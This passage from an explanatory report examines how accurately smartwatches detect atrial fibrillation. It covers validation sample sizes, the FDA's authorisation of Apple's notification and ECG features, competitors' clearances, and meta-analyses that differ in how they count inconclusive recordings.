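*S* is the expected sensitivity, *L* the margin of error, *P* the prevalence of the disease, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. If the sensitivity is about 90% and the margin is five percentage points, the formula without *P* gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3, rounded up to 139 people with a confirmed diagnosis. Dividing by *P* gives the number of people researchers must examine to find that many.

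| Share of people with the disease | People to examine |
|---|---|
| 47%, as in the pooled Apple Watch studies | 295 |
| 10% | 1,383 |
| 1% | 13,830 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1.4 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 138 million |

Halving the margin of error quadruples all of these numbers.

Researchers can examine fewer people by recruiting patients who already have a diagnosis, which helps explain why almost half the participants in the Apple Watch studies had AF. But this introduces two of the changes described above. AF is much more common in the study than among ordinary wearers, and patients with a known diagnosis may differ from people with undiagnosed AF.

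A system that covers 20 diseases, each found in one person in 10,000, needs 139 confirmed cases of each, or 2,780 in total. Separate studies would have to examine about 28 million people. A single study could use the same 1.4 million people for all 20, but would have to check each person for every disease, which again means 28 million reference results.

A recent study of a laboratory test illustrates this on a small scale. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared a nasal swab test for 22 viruses and bacteria with an established test, using 1,482 specimens collected at three American sites between December and May. Twelve of the 22 targets met the accuracy criteria, seven had good results but too few positive specimens for a firm estimate, and three did not appear in any of them. The researchers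 added frozen specimens and specimens they had made themselves, but did not treat these as a substitute for new patients.

Many diseases may not have enough patients. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) counted 6,172 rare diseases in Orphanet, a European database. Of the 3,585 with usable data, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million. For 2,496 of them, the literature describes only individual cases, 85,680 in total. That is an average of 34 patients per disease, about a quarter of the 139 needed.

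Counting diseases makes the problem look larger than it is, because most of them are so rare. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that 390 diseases account for more than 98% of the people with a rare disease. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* reported a similar result, with 404 diseases accounting for 98% of patients. A developer could therefore leave out thousands of diseases and miss few people. But testing 390 diseases to the same standard would still require about 54,000 confirmed cases.

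Checking for more conditions also makes false positives more likely. If a system checks for 26 conditions separately, each with a specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent, about 23% of healthy people (1 − 0.99^26) will get at least one false diagnosis. To keep that share at 1%, each check would need a specificity of about 99.96%.

### The same question for every kind of heart

One objection is that checking for only one condition does not narrow the range of people who use the device. Wearers' hearts vary widely, and the software has to classify every one as AF or not AF. On this view, the device still encounters all the same unfamiliar diseases, grouped together as "not AF".

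The objection is correct about the inputs, but the single label still makes the task easier. The software does not need to tell two rare rhythm disorders apart if neither looks like AF. Its developers can concentrate on the conditions that resemble AF and include them in the training data as examples of "not AF", as Apple did with extra beats.

Work by Roy and colleagues suggests that such examples also help with conditions the software was not trained on. Software trained only on common skin conditions ranked an unseen condition as more unusual than a common one 72% of the time. This rose to 79% when the researchers added 68 rare conditions to the training data and changed the training method. The improvement continued as they added more conditions, with no sign of levelling off. But at 79% the software still makes many mistakes, so examples of known look-alikes are unlikely to protect it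 fully against new ones.

How much the objection matters depends on how many wearers have a rhythm that resembles AF. If few do, the narrow device keeps its advantage. Such rhythms may be common among older people with heart disease, and for them the advantage could shrink a good deal.

### Use outside the label

Excluding certain users from a device's approved use reduces unfamiliar cases only if those people don't use it. Regulators cleared Apple's notification feature for people with no history of AF, but *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* notes that people who already have AF increasingly use such devices to manage it. Children use the watches too, although regulators authorised the AF features only for adults. *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* describes 41 young patients who used an Apple Watch during symptoms, 18 by recording an ECG and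 23 through its high heart rate alert. In 29 cases, the watch's findings led doctors to diagnose a new rhythm disorder.

Those children benefited from off-label use, so it is not always harmful. Their doctors could read the ECG themselves and did not have to rely on the software's classification. People with known AF also raise the prevalence among users, which raises the PPV. The greater danger for them is that they may take the absence of an alert as proof that their AF has gone away.

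Software can enforce some limits by itself, such as a range of heart rates, but it cannot detect from the pulse whether someone has had AF before, so it has to rely on what the wearer reports. In the error formula, *u* therefore depends on how people behave after buying the watch, and no accuracy study can determine it in advance. Kläs and colleagues recommend estimating it from records of actual use and expert judgement, and revising it as conditions change. Zvuloni and colleagues note that smartwatches produce a steady supply of recordings without diagnoses, so a maker can notice that its users have changed without knowing whether the software still works for them.

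This objection weakens the premise about excluded users more than any other. The single sensor and the single question remain whoever wears the watch.

### Whether varied training data help more

The most serious objection is that a broad system might cope better with unfamiliar cases because it has learned from more varied data, so narrow software could be more fragile. This applies above all to foundation models, which developers train on large, varied datasets before adapting them to particular tasks.

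Some evidence supports it. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared a network trained for a single task, outlining structures such as breast tumours, with an adapted foundation model. On images from the same source as the training data, the single-task network did equally well, and for breast images it needed only a fraction of the available data. On images from another source, it fell behind even when trained on all the data. Randomly distorting the training images improved its results on these images the most, which also suggests that variety helps. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) compared models for tissue slides and found that robustness depended more on model design and the diversity of the training data than on model size.

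Other studies found that more varied training data can fail to help or can make results worse. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) cites several in which training on large collections did not by itself make a model reliable on unfamiliar data. For ECGs, *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025) found that combining several groups of patients in the initial training markedly worsened results on unfamiliar data. That result comes from one training method, and the researchers propose a change to it to reduce the effect.

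*MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested how well models answered questions about deliberately degraded medical images. Scores fell by less than 20% for models built for medicine and by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025. But general-purpose models had scored higher on these questions overall, and much stronger ones have since come out.

*Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence to a watch. It compares models trained on PPG with general models trained on data such as weather, traffic and finance. The PPG models did best overall across 23 evaluations. Their advantage appeared mainly on tasks that the pulse wave directly reflects, including AF detection, and when the researchers left the main part of each model unchanged. It narrowed when they retrained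 the whole model for each task. The PPG models specialised in one type of signal, not one disease, so the comparison supports the premise about a single sensor more than the premise about a single question.

The evidence is mixed, and the objection also fails to distinguish between varied training data and a wide range of target conditions. A company can train a model on varied data and still use it to detect only AF. If varied data make software more robust, a narrow device can benefit too, while still having one sensor, one question to answer and far fewer conditions to validate.

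The objection would be stronger if training a model to name other conditions also improved its detection of AF, and there is limited evidence that it might. When Roy and colleagues gave each rare skin condition in the training data its own label, instead of one label for all of them, accuracy on the common conditions rose from 72.8% to 75.6%. Detection of unseen conditions improved by a similar amount. By analogy, AF software might do better if it learned to recognise several other rhythms, even if it reported only AF to the wearer.

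### What the studies should find

If the argument is right, most errors should come from unusual signals and from people whose rhythms resemble AF, and few should come from clean recordings of a normal rhythm. If clean recordings of a normal rhythm cause most of the errors, the software is making mistakes on familiar cases, and its narrow scope does little to explain its accuracy.

Unusual groups of patients should have more unclassified recordings, but accuracy on their classified recordings should be close to that in ordinary patients. If accuracy fell without more recordings being left unclassified, that would mean the software fails to flag unfamiliar cases. Accuracy should also be lower in people the label excludes, and if it is just as high, excluding them does little to improve accuracy.

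PPV should fall when a feature moves from clinics, where AF is common, to the general public. The lower prevalence alone causes a predictable fall, such as the drop from 97% to 24% calculated above. If PPV falls further than prevalence predicts, the signal or the people have probably changed as well. A study has to measure sensitivity and specificity to separate these effects.

Expanding software to detect more conditions with the same sensor should increase errors, unclassified recordings or both, especially for rare conditions. A fair comparison has to include data from new sources, because the two systems in the example had identical error rates on familiar cases. If a broad system detects AF on new data as well as single-condition software does, diagnoses other conditions reliably and leaves no more recordings unclassified, the main argument for a narrow scope will be its lower validation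 cost.

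## What regulators reviewed and what they authorised

A device that looks for only one condition gives a regulator less to check. The FDA received Apple's request to market the notification feature on 9 August and granted it 33 days later, although the law allows 120 days (FDA, 2018). It authorised Apple's ECG app on the same day. Earlier contact between the agency and Apple probably sped up the review. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency's leaders said that the FDA "worked closely with the company" while Apple developed and tested the software.

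The clinical evidence for the notification feature was limited. It came from 226 people who had all already received an alert, and the main result missed its target.

### Two routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Devices in Class II, the middle class, must meet specific requirements, called special controls, as well as the general rules on manufacturing, labelling and reporting harm.

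Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. In 2018 Apple had no suitable predicate for its notification feature, so it used the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses a new type of device and writes rules for the whole type.

Later makers could then use Apple's feature as their predicate, as Fitbit did in 2022. Each of them still has to file a 510(k) before selling a product, because the FDA declined to exempt this type of device. The rules are in section 870.2790 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 870.2790), to which FDA's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) added them. There are five special controls:

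1. Clinical tests must show how well the detection algorithm performs under the expected conditions of use.
2. The maker must verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards, and document the algorithm with its inputs and outputs.
3. Laboratory tests must show that the device can recognise an optical signal of adequate quality.
4. Usability tests must show that people can use the device with only its labelling as a guide, interpret its output correctly and know when to seek medical care.
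5. The labelling must cover the required hardware, the situations in which the device may perform worse, the clinical results, what the device measures, and how to interpret it.

None of these sets a minimum accuracy or specifies which measure of accuracy a maker must report. The corresponding rules for ECG software, 21 CFR 870.2345, require sensitivity and either specificity or PPV. For the notification features, the main clinical result in both Apple's 2018 file and Fitbit's 2022 file was PPV alone, which does not measure how much AF a feature misses.

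Legally, only the software is the medical device. Apple was already selling the watch, its optical sensor and a display of heart rate variability based on the same tachograms. The same measurement can therefore support either an ordinary consumer function or a medical device, depending on what the manufacturer claims the software can find in it.

### What Apple's 2018 study measured

Apple used data from participants who joined the Apple Heart Study between 30 November 2017 and 22 June 2018. They had to be at least 22 years old and live in the United States. People who reported having AF or atrial flutter, or taking anticoagulants, could not join.

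After a first alert, participants had a video consultation and, unless they needed emergency care, received an ECG patch to wear for up to seven days. During that time, the watch kept checking their pulse but recorded any further alerts without showing them. Two experts classified each ECG strip without knowing the watch's result, and a third settled disagreements. They counted atrial flutter as AF because the two can be hard to tell apart on an ECG.

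The FDA's summary of the results, available through Innolitics, starts with 269 people. Apple excluded 27 because of problems with their data and 16 who had no patch recording. The remaining 226 wore the patch for an average of 6.3 days, during which their watches recorded 10,432 tachograms and classified 2,634 as irregular. The study produced three main figures, which answer different questions:

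| Question | Result | Confidence limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a single tachogram looked irregular, was the heart in AF? | 66.6% | At least 63.0% | Main result, missed its target |
| When the software produced another alert, was the heart in AF? | 78.9% (45 of 57 people) | 66.1% to 88.6% | Secondary result, no target |
| Did the patch find AF at any time during the week? | 41.6% (94 of 226 people) | 35.1% to 48.3% | Analysis added afterwards |

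The main result missed its target, which the FDA blacked out but which was presumably above 63.0%, the lower confidence limit. A single irregular tachogram does not trigger an alert, so the second figure is closer to what wearers experience, which makes the missed target less important. But the second figure is based on only 57 people, and Apple had set no target for it in advance.

The 78.9% figure probably also overstates how often a first alert is correct, because everyone in the analysis had already had one alert, which made AF far more common among them than among ordinary wearers. The third figure probably understates it. AF that comes and goes may have stopped before the patch arrived, so a week without AF does not prove that the first alert was false.

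The same numbers give a rough estimate of sensitivity. The patch found AF in 94 people, and 45 of them (48%) had an alert that coincided with AF. The feature therefore missed about half of the people with AF that week, even though it had alerted all of them before. Some of the missed episodes may have been too short to trigger an alert.

### Whether the FDA's reasons hold

The FDA argued that the feature identifies people who are likely to benefit from an ECG. A week of recording with an ECG patch found AF in 41.6% of people who had received an alert, so the patches were often useful. In the study by Diederichsen and colleagues, 30 days of continuous recording would have found AF in roughly 11% of participants, all of whom had risk factors for stroke. The FDA's argument is convincing on this point, though the two groups differed in other ways.

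The FDA also expected the feature to help people under 65, who fall outside the traditional high-risk group. The benefit to them is less certain, because they tend to have fewer of the other stroke risk factors that make anticoagulants worth taking. The agency inferred the benefit from the general value of early detection, and its summary includes no data on whether alerts prevent strokes.

The FDA concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks in "a general population", but the study analysed only people who had received an alert, so it could not show how many wearers with AF never get one. The participants were also unrepresentative, as about four in five were men, 89% were White, and only seven of the 269 were Black. Apple separately tested the algorithm on 1.3 million measurements from 1,124 people and found no clinically relevant difference between the lightest and darkest skin tones.

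The FDA relied on labelling and usability tests to prevent wearers from misreading the results. In Apple's test, 37 people set up the app, waited about an hour and then answered questions in a simulated home. All but one said that the absence of an alert would not affect their medical decisions. All 35 who received a simulated alert said they would not reduce their care if they had acute symptoms. But a perfect score from 35 people is still compatible with a failure rate of about 8%, and after months without an alert, people may act differently from how they said they would.

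The FDA's decision was reasonable for a tool that sends people to get an ECG. The study reported no serious harm from the device, and an ECG can show that an alert was false. The evidence on missed AF was much weaker, and the FDA dealt with this mainly by requiring a warning that the absence of an alert does not mean the wearer is healthy.

### What version 2.0 added

In 2021 Apple supplied the missing measures of accuracy when it applied for clearance of the version with a neural network. It enrolled 573 people, some with diagnosed AF and some with no known history of it, who wore a watch and an ECG patch for up to 13 days. According to the summary at Innolitics, the main analysis included 432 of them:

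| | AF on the patch | No AF on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 124 | 2 |
| No alert | 16 | 290 |

Sensitivity was 88.6% and specificity was 99.3%. An alert counted towards sensitivity only if it coincided with AF on the patch. The other 141 people contributed only to secondary analyses, did not complete the study, or both. The summary does not break that number down, so readers cannot tell whether their absence affected the results.

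The 88.6% sensitivity may overstate how well the feature detects AF in the people it is meant for. Apple included people with diagnosed AF, whom its label excludes, and they may have longer or more frequent episodes than people with undiagnosed AF. This could also help explain the gap between 88.6% and the 48% calculated from the 2018 study. The newer software could explain much of the gap only if the old version did far worse on the 2021 data, and the summary gives no figures for the old version.

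In this study, 124 of 126 alerts were correct, a PPV of 98%, but about a third of the participants had AF. If only 1% of wearers had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 57%. That estimate is uncertain because the study had only two false alerts. The 95% confidence interval for specificity, about 97.5% to 99.9%, corresponds to a PPV of 27% to 92%. The figures also cover less than two weeks, and people who wear a watch for years have many more chances of a false alert.

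### The ECG app's files

Apple tested the first ECG app at five sites on 602 people, about half of whom were in AF when they enrolled. After five minutes of rest and coaching on how to hold the watch, each person had a 30-second watch recording and a 12-lead ECG at the same time. Three cardiologists read the ECGs without knowing the app's result, and a majority vote settled the diagnosis. The table shows the recordings for which the app gave a result, using figures from the FDA summary at Innolitics.

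| App's result | AF on the 12-lead ECG | Normal rhythm on the 12-lead ECG |
|---|---|---|
| AF | 236 | 1 |
| Sinus rhythm | 4 | 238 |
| Unclassified | 7 | 6 |
| Unreadable | 30 | 18 |

Sensitivity was 98.3% (236 of 240) and specificity 99.6% (238 of 239), well above the targets of 90% and 92%. But these figures leave out the bottom two rows. With those rows included, the app recognised AF in 236 of 277 people in AF, or 85.2%. The app was more likely to give no answer for people in AF than for people in normal rhythm, mainly because more of their recordings were unreadable.

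The headline figures also leave out almost every rhythm that might confuse the software. The cardiologists classed only 14 recordings as "other", a category that included frequent extra beats, some other rhythm disorders and AF faster than 120 beats a minute. The app gave a result for 13 of them: sinus rhythm for four, AF for two and no classification for seven. These are far too few recordings to test whether the app handles unfamiliar rhythms safely. Apple had also excluded people who had pacemakers, took drugs for rhythm disorders or had a history of life-threatening rhythms.

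The watch recordings were more useful to cardiologists than the software's classification would suggest. Cardiologists who read them never confused AF with normal rhythm, though they found 35 recordings unreadable. In a subset of 126 people, technicians judged 125 of the traces equivalent to the matching lead of the 12-lead ECG. But the FDA authorised the trace "for informational use only", because this visual comparison could not establish whether the trace was good enough for diagnosis. The ESC, by contrast, accepts such a trace for diagnosis once a physician has read it.

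Version 2 of the ECG app, which covers heart rates up to 150 beats per minute, received clearance in October 2020. Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.3% in a study of about 546 people. These figures again exclude recordings that the software could not classify.

### What the intended use allows

The FDA's authorisation applies to a specific purpose and group of users. For the notification feature, the FDA letter sets these conditions:

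| Condition | What it means for the wearer |
|---|---|
| The feature identifies rhythms "suggestive of" AF. | An alert is a reason to get an ECG. It is not a diagnosis. |
| It is available over the counter. | Nobody needs a prescription to turn it on. |
| It does not report every episode, and the absence of an alert does not rule out disease. | A person can have AF for years without receiving an alert. |
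| It works when it has enough data, and collects them only while the wearer is still. | It is not a continuous monitor. |
| It can supplement a decision about AF screening, together with the wearer's risk factors. | An alert means more in someone who already has a high risk of AF. |
| It does not replace traditional diagnosis or treatment. | Wearers should not change their medication because of it. |
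| It is not for people under 22. | Apple has not tested it in them. |
| It is not for people who already have an AF diagnosis. | They should not use it to check whether their AF has returned. |

The last two conditions limit who may use the feature, while most of the others limit how its results may be interpreted. The age limit comes from medical device law, which defines everyone under 22 as a paediatric patient. Apple would have needed separate evidence to include younger users, even though a 21-year-old's heart is not meaningfully different from a 22-year-old's.

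The condition about missing alerts most affects how a regulator or wearer can judge the device. Since the regulation sets no minimum sensitivity, a watch that fails to detect someone's AF is still working as authorised. The condition discloses the feature's limits but leaves the wearer responsible for remembering them.

The ECG app has slightly different limits. The FDA does not recommend it for people with known rhythm disorders other than AF. Its formal indications do not exclude people with diagnosed AF, who made up about half of Apple's study, but a separate list of limitations in the same summary does.

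Wearers mostly have to judge for themselves whether they are among the people the feature is meant for. According to Innolitics, Fitbit tested whether 33 people could tell if its similar feature was meant for them, and concluded that they could. The public summary does not give the number of mistakes they made.

### A separate feature for people with AF

In June 2022 the FDA cleared AFib History, an Apple feature for people already diagnosed with AF. It estimates the share of time the wearer spent in AF over the past week and shows patterns by day of the week and time of day, but it gives no alerts. According to Innolitics' *Atrial Fibrillation History Feature*, Apple used the same neural network and changed only the threshold at which it classifies a tachogram as AF.

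| Results per tachogram | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Notification feature 2.0 | 85.5% | 99.6% |
| AFib History | 92.6% | 98.8% |

The lower threshold roughly halves the share of AF tachograms that the software misses but triples the share of other tachograms that it wrongly flags. This makes sense for people who spend much of their time in AF. If the feature's estimate were just the share of tachograms flagged, a person in AF half the time would get 47% with the new threshold and 43% with the old one. But a person in AF 2% of the time would get 3.0% with the new threshold and 2.1% with the old one.

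Apple enrolled 413 people with AF to test the weekly estimates and used 280 in the main analysis. On average, the estimates were 0.67 percentage points above the figure from an ECG patch, and 260 of the 280 were within five points of it. A few were much further off. The limits of agreement (two standard deviations either side of the average difference) were −11.4 and +12.8 points. An error of five points is small for someone who is in AF half the time, but it could hide a large relative change in someone who is in AF 3% of the time.

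The FDA cleared AFib History through a 510(k) with notification feature 2.0 as its predicate, even though AFib History is for people with diagnosed AF and the notification feature excludes them. This was possible because the FDA distinguishes a device's general purpose from the specific people and situations it is for. Both features are meant to analyse the pulse for irregular rhythms without making a diagnosis. A maker can therefore move to a different group of users without a new De Novo request, but it still has to submit evidence for that group, as Apple did.

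### How far Apple may change the software

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2023, Apple has been able to make some changes without one under what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan.

Apple submitted the plan with software that was otherwise identical to version 2.0, so it needed no new clinical study. Apple may retrain the neural network and adjust the confirmation rule, but only within limits that the summary at Innolitics lists:

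- The type of signal from the sensor and the type of output must stay the same.
- The intended use must stay the same.
- The network must keep its structure and its number of adjustable values.
- A change to the network may not include a change to the confirmation rule, and vice versa.

Apple can use the plan to make some improvements to the software, but not to look for another disease or extend the feature to children.

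Comparing every new version with version 2.0, rather than the previous version, guards against small losses in performance adding up over successive updates. The public summary does not give the permitted margins, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse than version 2.0 a new version is allowed to be.

The test data must also meet minimum requirements for participants' age, sex, race and skin tone, based on the US population. These requirements address one weakness of the 2018 study, which had few Black participants. The summary mentions no minimum for people with other irregular rhythms, so the data may include too few of them.

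Apple breaks the law if it makes a significant change outside the plan without a new 510(k). For changes within the plan, the updated instructions must describe how well the algorithm performs.

### Other companies

FDA's *Medical Devices that Incorporate Sensor-based Digital Health Technology*, which runs to September 2025, shows that most of Apple's main competitors have an authorised ECG app, while fewer have an authorised background notification feature. The list is incomplete, so a company may have an authorisation that does not appear on it.

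| Company | ECG app | Background notification |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | September 2018 | September 2018 |
| Samsung | August 2020 | May 2023, as part of its ECG app |
| Fitbit (Google) | September 2020 | April 2022 |
| Garmin | January 2023 | None listed |
| WHOOP | April 2025 | None listed |
| Withings | June 2025 | None listed |

Withings also obtained clearance in October 2021 for Scan Monitor, which the FDA placed in a different category. The company's June 2025 app was still the newest over-the-counter ECG app in June 2026, according to Innolitics' *QDA · Electrocardiograph Software For Over-The-Counter Use*.

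Fitbit's file reports a higher PPV than Apple's 2018 file. In Fitbit's study, people whose data showed signs of AF had a video consultation and then wore an ECG patch for a week. Of the 225 who had another positive result during that week, 98.2% had AF on the patch, compared with 78.9% of 57 people in Apple's study. Fitbit's reliance on long periods of stillness and sleep may have raised its PPV, but the two companies recruited different people, so the comparison does not prove that Fitbit's software is better. Fitbit's summary also gives no sensitivity, and an algorithm that flagged only the clearest cases and missed a lot of AF could have achieved the same PPV.

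FDA's *Product Classification* now lists software that detects a loss of pulse under section 870.2790, the regulation written for Apple's AF feature, but as a separate type of product.

### Outside the United States

Apple uses nearly the same limits abroad. Its February 2023 instructions for other countries describe the notification feature's purpose in the European Union in the same terms as in the United States, including the minimum age of 22 and the exclusion of people with diagnosed AF. They cite the same study of 573 people as evidence. Apple must also tell European users where to report serious incidents, so the instructions direct them to Apple and to the responsible authority in their country.

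The instructions list registrations or licences for the feature in countries including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Peru. South Korea classifies it as a medical device in the category of portable ECG analysis software, although the feature analyses the optical pulse signal. Russia's health authority does not consider it a medical device, but Apple gives Russian users the same warnings. The instructions have no entries for the United Kingdom or China, so they do not show how regulators there classify the feature.

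Apple's international instructions cite only the one clinical study, so these differences in legal status do not reflect differences in the evidence. Registration in another country therefore does not independently confirm that the feature works in that country's population. Nearly 88% of the study's participants were White, and only 2.4% were neither White nor Black.

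## Accuracy against a reference electrocardiogram

Apple chose the patients and the conditions in the studies it submitted to the FDA. Researchers have since run many other studies of smartwatches, mostly on patients in hospitals and cardiology clinics. Usually, the patient makes a watch recording during or straight after a 12-lead ECG, which cardiologists read. Each person contributes only one or two recordings, so it matters little whether researchers count recordings or people. To count episodes, they need a reference that runs for days or months, such as an implanted monitor.

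### Who takes part in the hospital studies

Hospital studies test only whether the software recognises a rhythm that is present during the recording, and their results depend heavily on which patients take part.

*Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram* (Pepplinkhuizen, Hoeksema and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 74 people in Amsterdam waiting for cardioversion, an electric shock that restores normal rhythm. Participants made a watch ECG before the treatment and, if it worked, another afterwards. This efficiently produced 65 recordings of AF and 64 of normal rhythm from a small group. But doctors schedule cardioversion for AF that lasts, so the study could not test short episodes. Its recordings without AF were all of normal rhythm, so it also could not test whether the software mistakes other rhythm disorders for AF.

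*Diagnostic Accuracy of Apple Watch Electrocardiogram for Atrial Fibrillation* rated seven of its 11 studies at high risk of bias in patient selection, mainly because researchers often recruited people already known to have AF. The highest sensitivity in the review, 98.3%, came from Apple's own study, in which about half the participants had AF. The lowest, 81.1%, came from a Saudi outpatient clinic where only 7% of the 469 patients had AF. The clinic had too few cases for a precise estimate, but its mix of patients was closer to ordinary use.

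### Pooled results and differences between brands

*Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 26 studies, found a sensitivity of 94.8% (95% confidence interval 91.9% to 96.7%) and a specificity of 96.1% (94.1% to 97.8%). Its abstract gives the specificity as 97%, which is within the confidence interval.

The amount of evidence varies widely between brands. Some studies tested several brands, so they count more than once in this table.

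| Watch | Studies | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch | 16 | 93.6% (89.5% to 96.2%) | 97.0% |
| Samsung | 4 | 96.6% (91.6% to 98.7%) | 95.8% |
| Withings, other than the study below | 4 | 88.6% (67.2% to 96.7%) | 95.0% |
| Withings ScanWatch | 1 | 96.3% (89.4% to 99.2%) | 100% |
| Amazfit | 1 | 98.7% (98.5% to 98.9%) | 98.9% |
| Seiko Epson | 1 | 98.0% (89.6% to 99.9%) | 90.6% |
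| Garmin Forerunner 945 | 1 | 97.0% (92.4% to 99.2%) | 88.2% |
| Fitbit Sense | 1 | 65.6% (52.3% to 77.3%) | 79.3% |

Even the Apple row mixes products, because three of its 16 studies tested the Kardia Band, another company's ECG strap.

Amazfit's sensitivity has the narrowest interval, far too narrow for a study of 78 people. It would require about 15,000 separate results, so the calculation must have counted recordings rather than people. Recordings from the same person tend to be similar, and treating them as independent makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

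The meta-analysis does not support a ranking of brands. Larger studies reported higher accuracy, and the differences between brands were no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for sample size. The researchers attribute the larger studies' better results to better methods. Some of the large samples may also consist of many recordings from few people, which could be part of the explanation.

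Chance explains almost none of the variation between the 26 studies, so the pooled figures are averages over quite different tests and patients. Partly because of this variation, the researchers rated the evidence as moderate in quality. They also found signs of publication bias. Earlier reviews were often weaker. *Keeping Pace with Wearables*, a review of reviews, rated four of the six reviews on rhythm disorders as low in quality and two as moderate. One of the two moderate-quality reviews had reported a pooled sensitivity of 100%.

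The 2025 meta-analysis also found PPG about as accurate as a watch ECG, but this comparison provides little information about how often each method produces a usable recording. In the Amazfit study, 45.4% of PPG recordings were of low quality, compared with 12.8% of ECGs. In other PPG studies, the share was 66% for the Garmin study, about 87% for two studies of an experimental Samsung wristband, and less than 4% for two others. A background feature can retry after a failed reading, but a short episode of AF may be over by then.

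### When the watch gives no answer

A study of the Withings ScanWatch shows how much inconclusive results can affect a watch's measured accuracy. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* (Campo, Elie and colleagues, 2022) tested the watch on 262 people, 100 of whom were in AF according to the 12-lead ECG. The published percentages imply that the watch recognised AF in 77 of the 100 and wrongly reported a normal rhythm in three. It classified the other 20 recordings as noise or another rhythm disorder.

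| How the 20 recordings count | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 77 of 80 | 96.3% |
| Missed AF | 77 of 100 | 77.0% |

The watch's performance is identical in both rows. The meta-analysis used the higher figure, which is the one in the brand table.

Fitbit's low score in the same table seems to follow the opposite rule. It comes from a study in Basel, Switzerland, that compared five devices in 201 patients. Fitbit's sensitivity and specificity correspond to 40 of 61 people and 111 of 140, and the two groups together include all 201 patients. Healio's *Manual review necessary to rule out AF in one-fourth of smartwatch ECG* (2023) reports that about a quarter of the study's recordings were inconclusive, so the calculation must have counted Fitbit's inconclusive results as errors. The gap of about 31 percentage points in sensitivity between the ScanWatch and the Fitbit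 is therefore weak evidence of which watch is better.

Another meta-analysis, limited to watch ECGs, found a lower sensitivity. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies and compared the software's classification with readings of the same traces by trained medical staff.

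| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recordings without a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 86% | 94% | 17% |
| Medical staff | 96% | 95% | 3% |

The last column excludes one outlying study from each row. Iqhrammullah and colleagues suggest that inconclusive results may partly explain the software's lower sensitivity. If the software were right 95% of the time when it gave an answer, and every study counted the 17% of recordings without an answer as missed, its sensitivity would be about 79%. The pooled figure of 86% lies between these two percentages, which suggests that the studies counted inconclusive results differently.

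Limits on heart rate only partly explain inconclusive results. The Apple Watch gave the most, at 20%, compared with 16% for Withings and 14% for the other brands together. It should have given the fewest, because it classifies rhythms at up to 150 beats a minute, compared with 120 for Samsung and 100 for Withings. Iqhrammullah and colleagues suspect that signal quality or sensitivity to interference is responsible.

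It is also unclear whether newer watches are more accurate. The review of 11 Apple Watch studies found higher accuracy with later models. In the analysis by Iqhrammullah and colleagues, however, studies published since 2023 had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 78%, compared with 88% and 96% in older ones. They write in their discussion that newer studies had better results, which contradicts their own table. The low specificity is probably due to several newer studies counting inconclusive results as errors, rather than to watches reporting AF in 22% of people without it.

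### Repeating the recording

Someone who gets an inconclusive result can try again. *Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing* (2025) describes a study that took this into account, with 296 participants at an Irish teaching hospital. The researchers calculated the Apple Watch's accuracy in three ways.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude inconclusive results | 96.1% | 97.9% |
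| Count them as errors | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Allow up to three attempts | 92.2% | 91.0% |

The first two rows imply that about 19% of first recordings from people in AF were inconclusive. If repeat attempts had failed independently at the same rate, fewer than 1% of people would have had no result after three attempts, and sensitivity would have been above 95%. Sensitivity was actually 92.2%, which suggests that about 4% still had no result, assuming that the app was as accurate on later attempts as on the first. A problem that makes one recording inconclusive, such as a very fast heart rate, often affects the next one too.

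The best of the three methods depends on the question. Excluding inconclusive results shows how reliable the app's answer is when it gives one. Allowing three attempts is closest to what a sensible wearer would do, so 92% is the best single estimate of how well the app recognises AF that is present when someone uses it. Counting inconclusive results as errors makes sense for people who stop after one recording. *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* (Abu-Alrub, Strik and colleagues, 2022) supports counting them as errors for patients in AF, because an inconclusive result may falsely reassure these patients and delay treatment.

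Counting inconclusive results as errors makes less sense for specificity, because an inconclusive result in a healthy person is a nuisance but not a false diagnosis of AF. In the Irish study, the app's specificity was 81% when inconclusive results were counted as errors, but it labelled fewer than 2% of first recordings from people without AF as AF.

The Irish researchers also ran the watch's recordings through a neural network, which gave 92% fewer inconclusive results. Its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 96.1%, even with the remaining inconclusive results counted as errors. Many of the recordings that Apple's app left unclassified must therefore have contained enough information for a diagnosis. The company PulseAI helped fund the study, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison.

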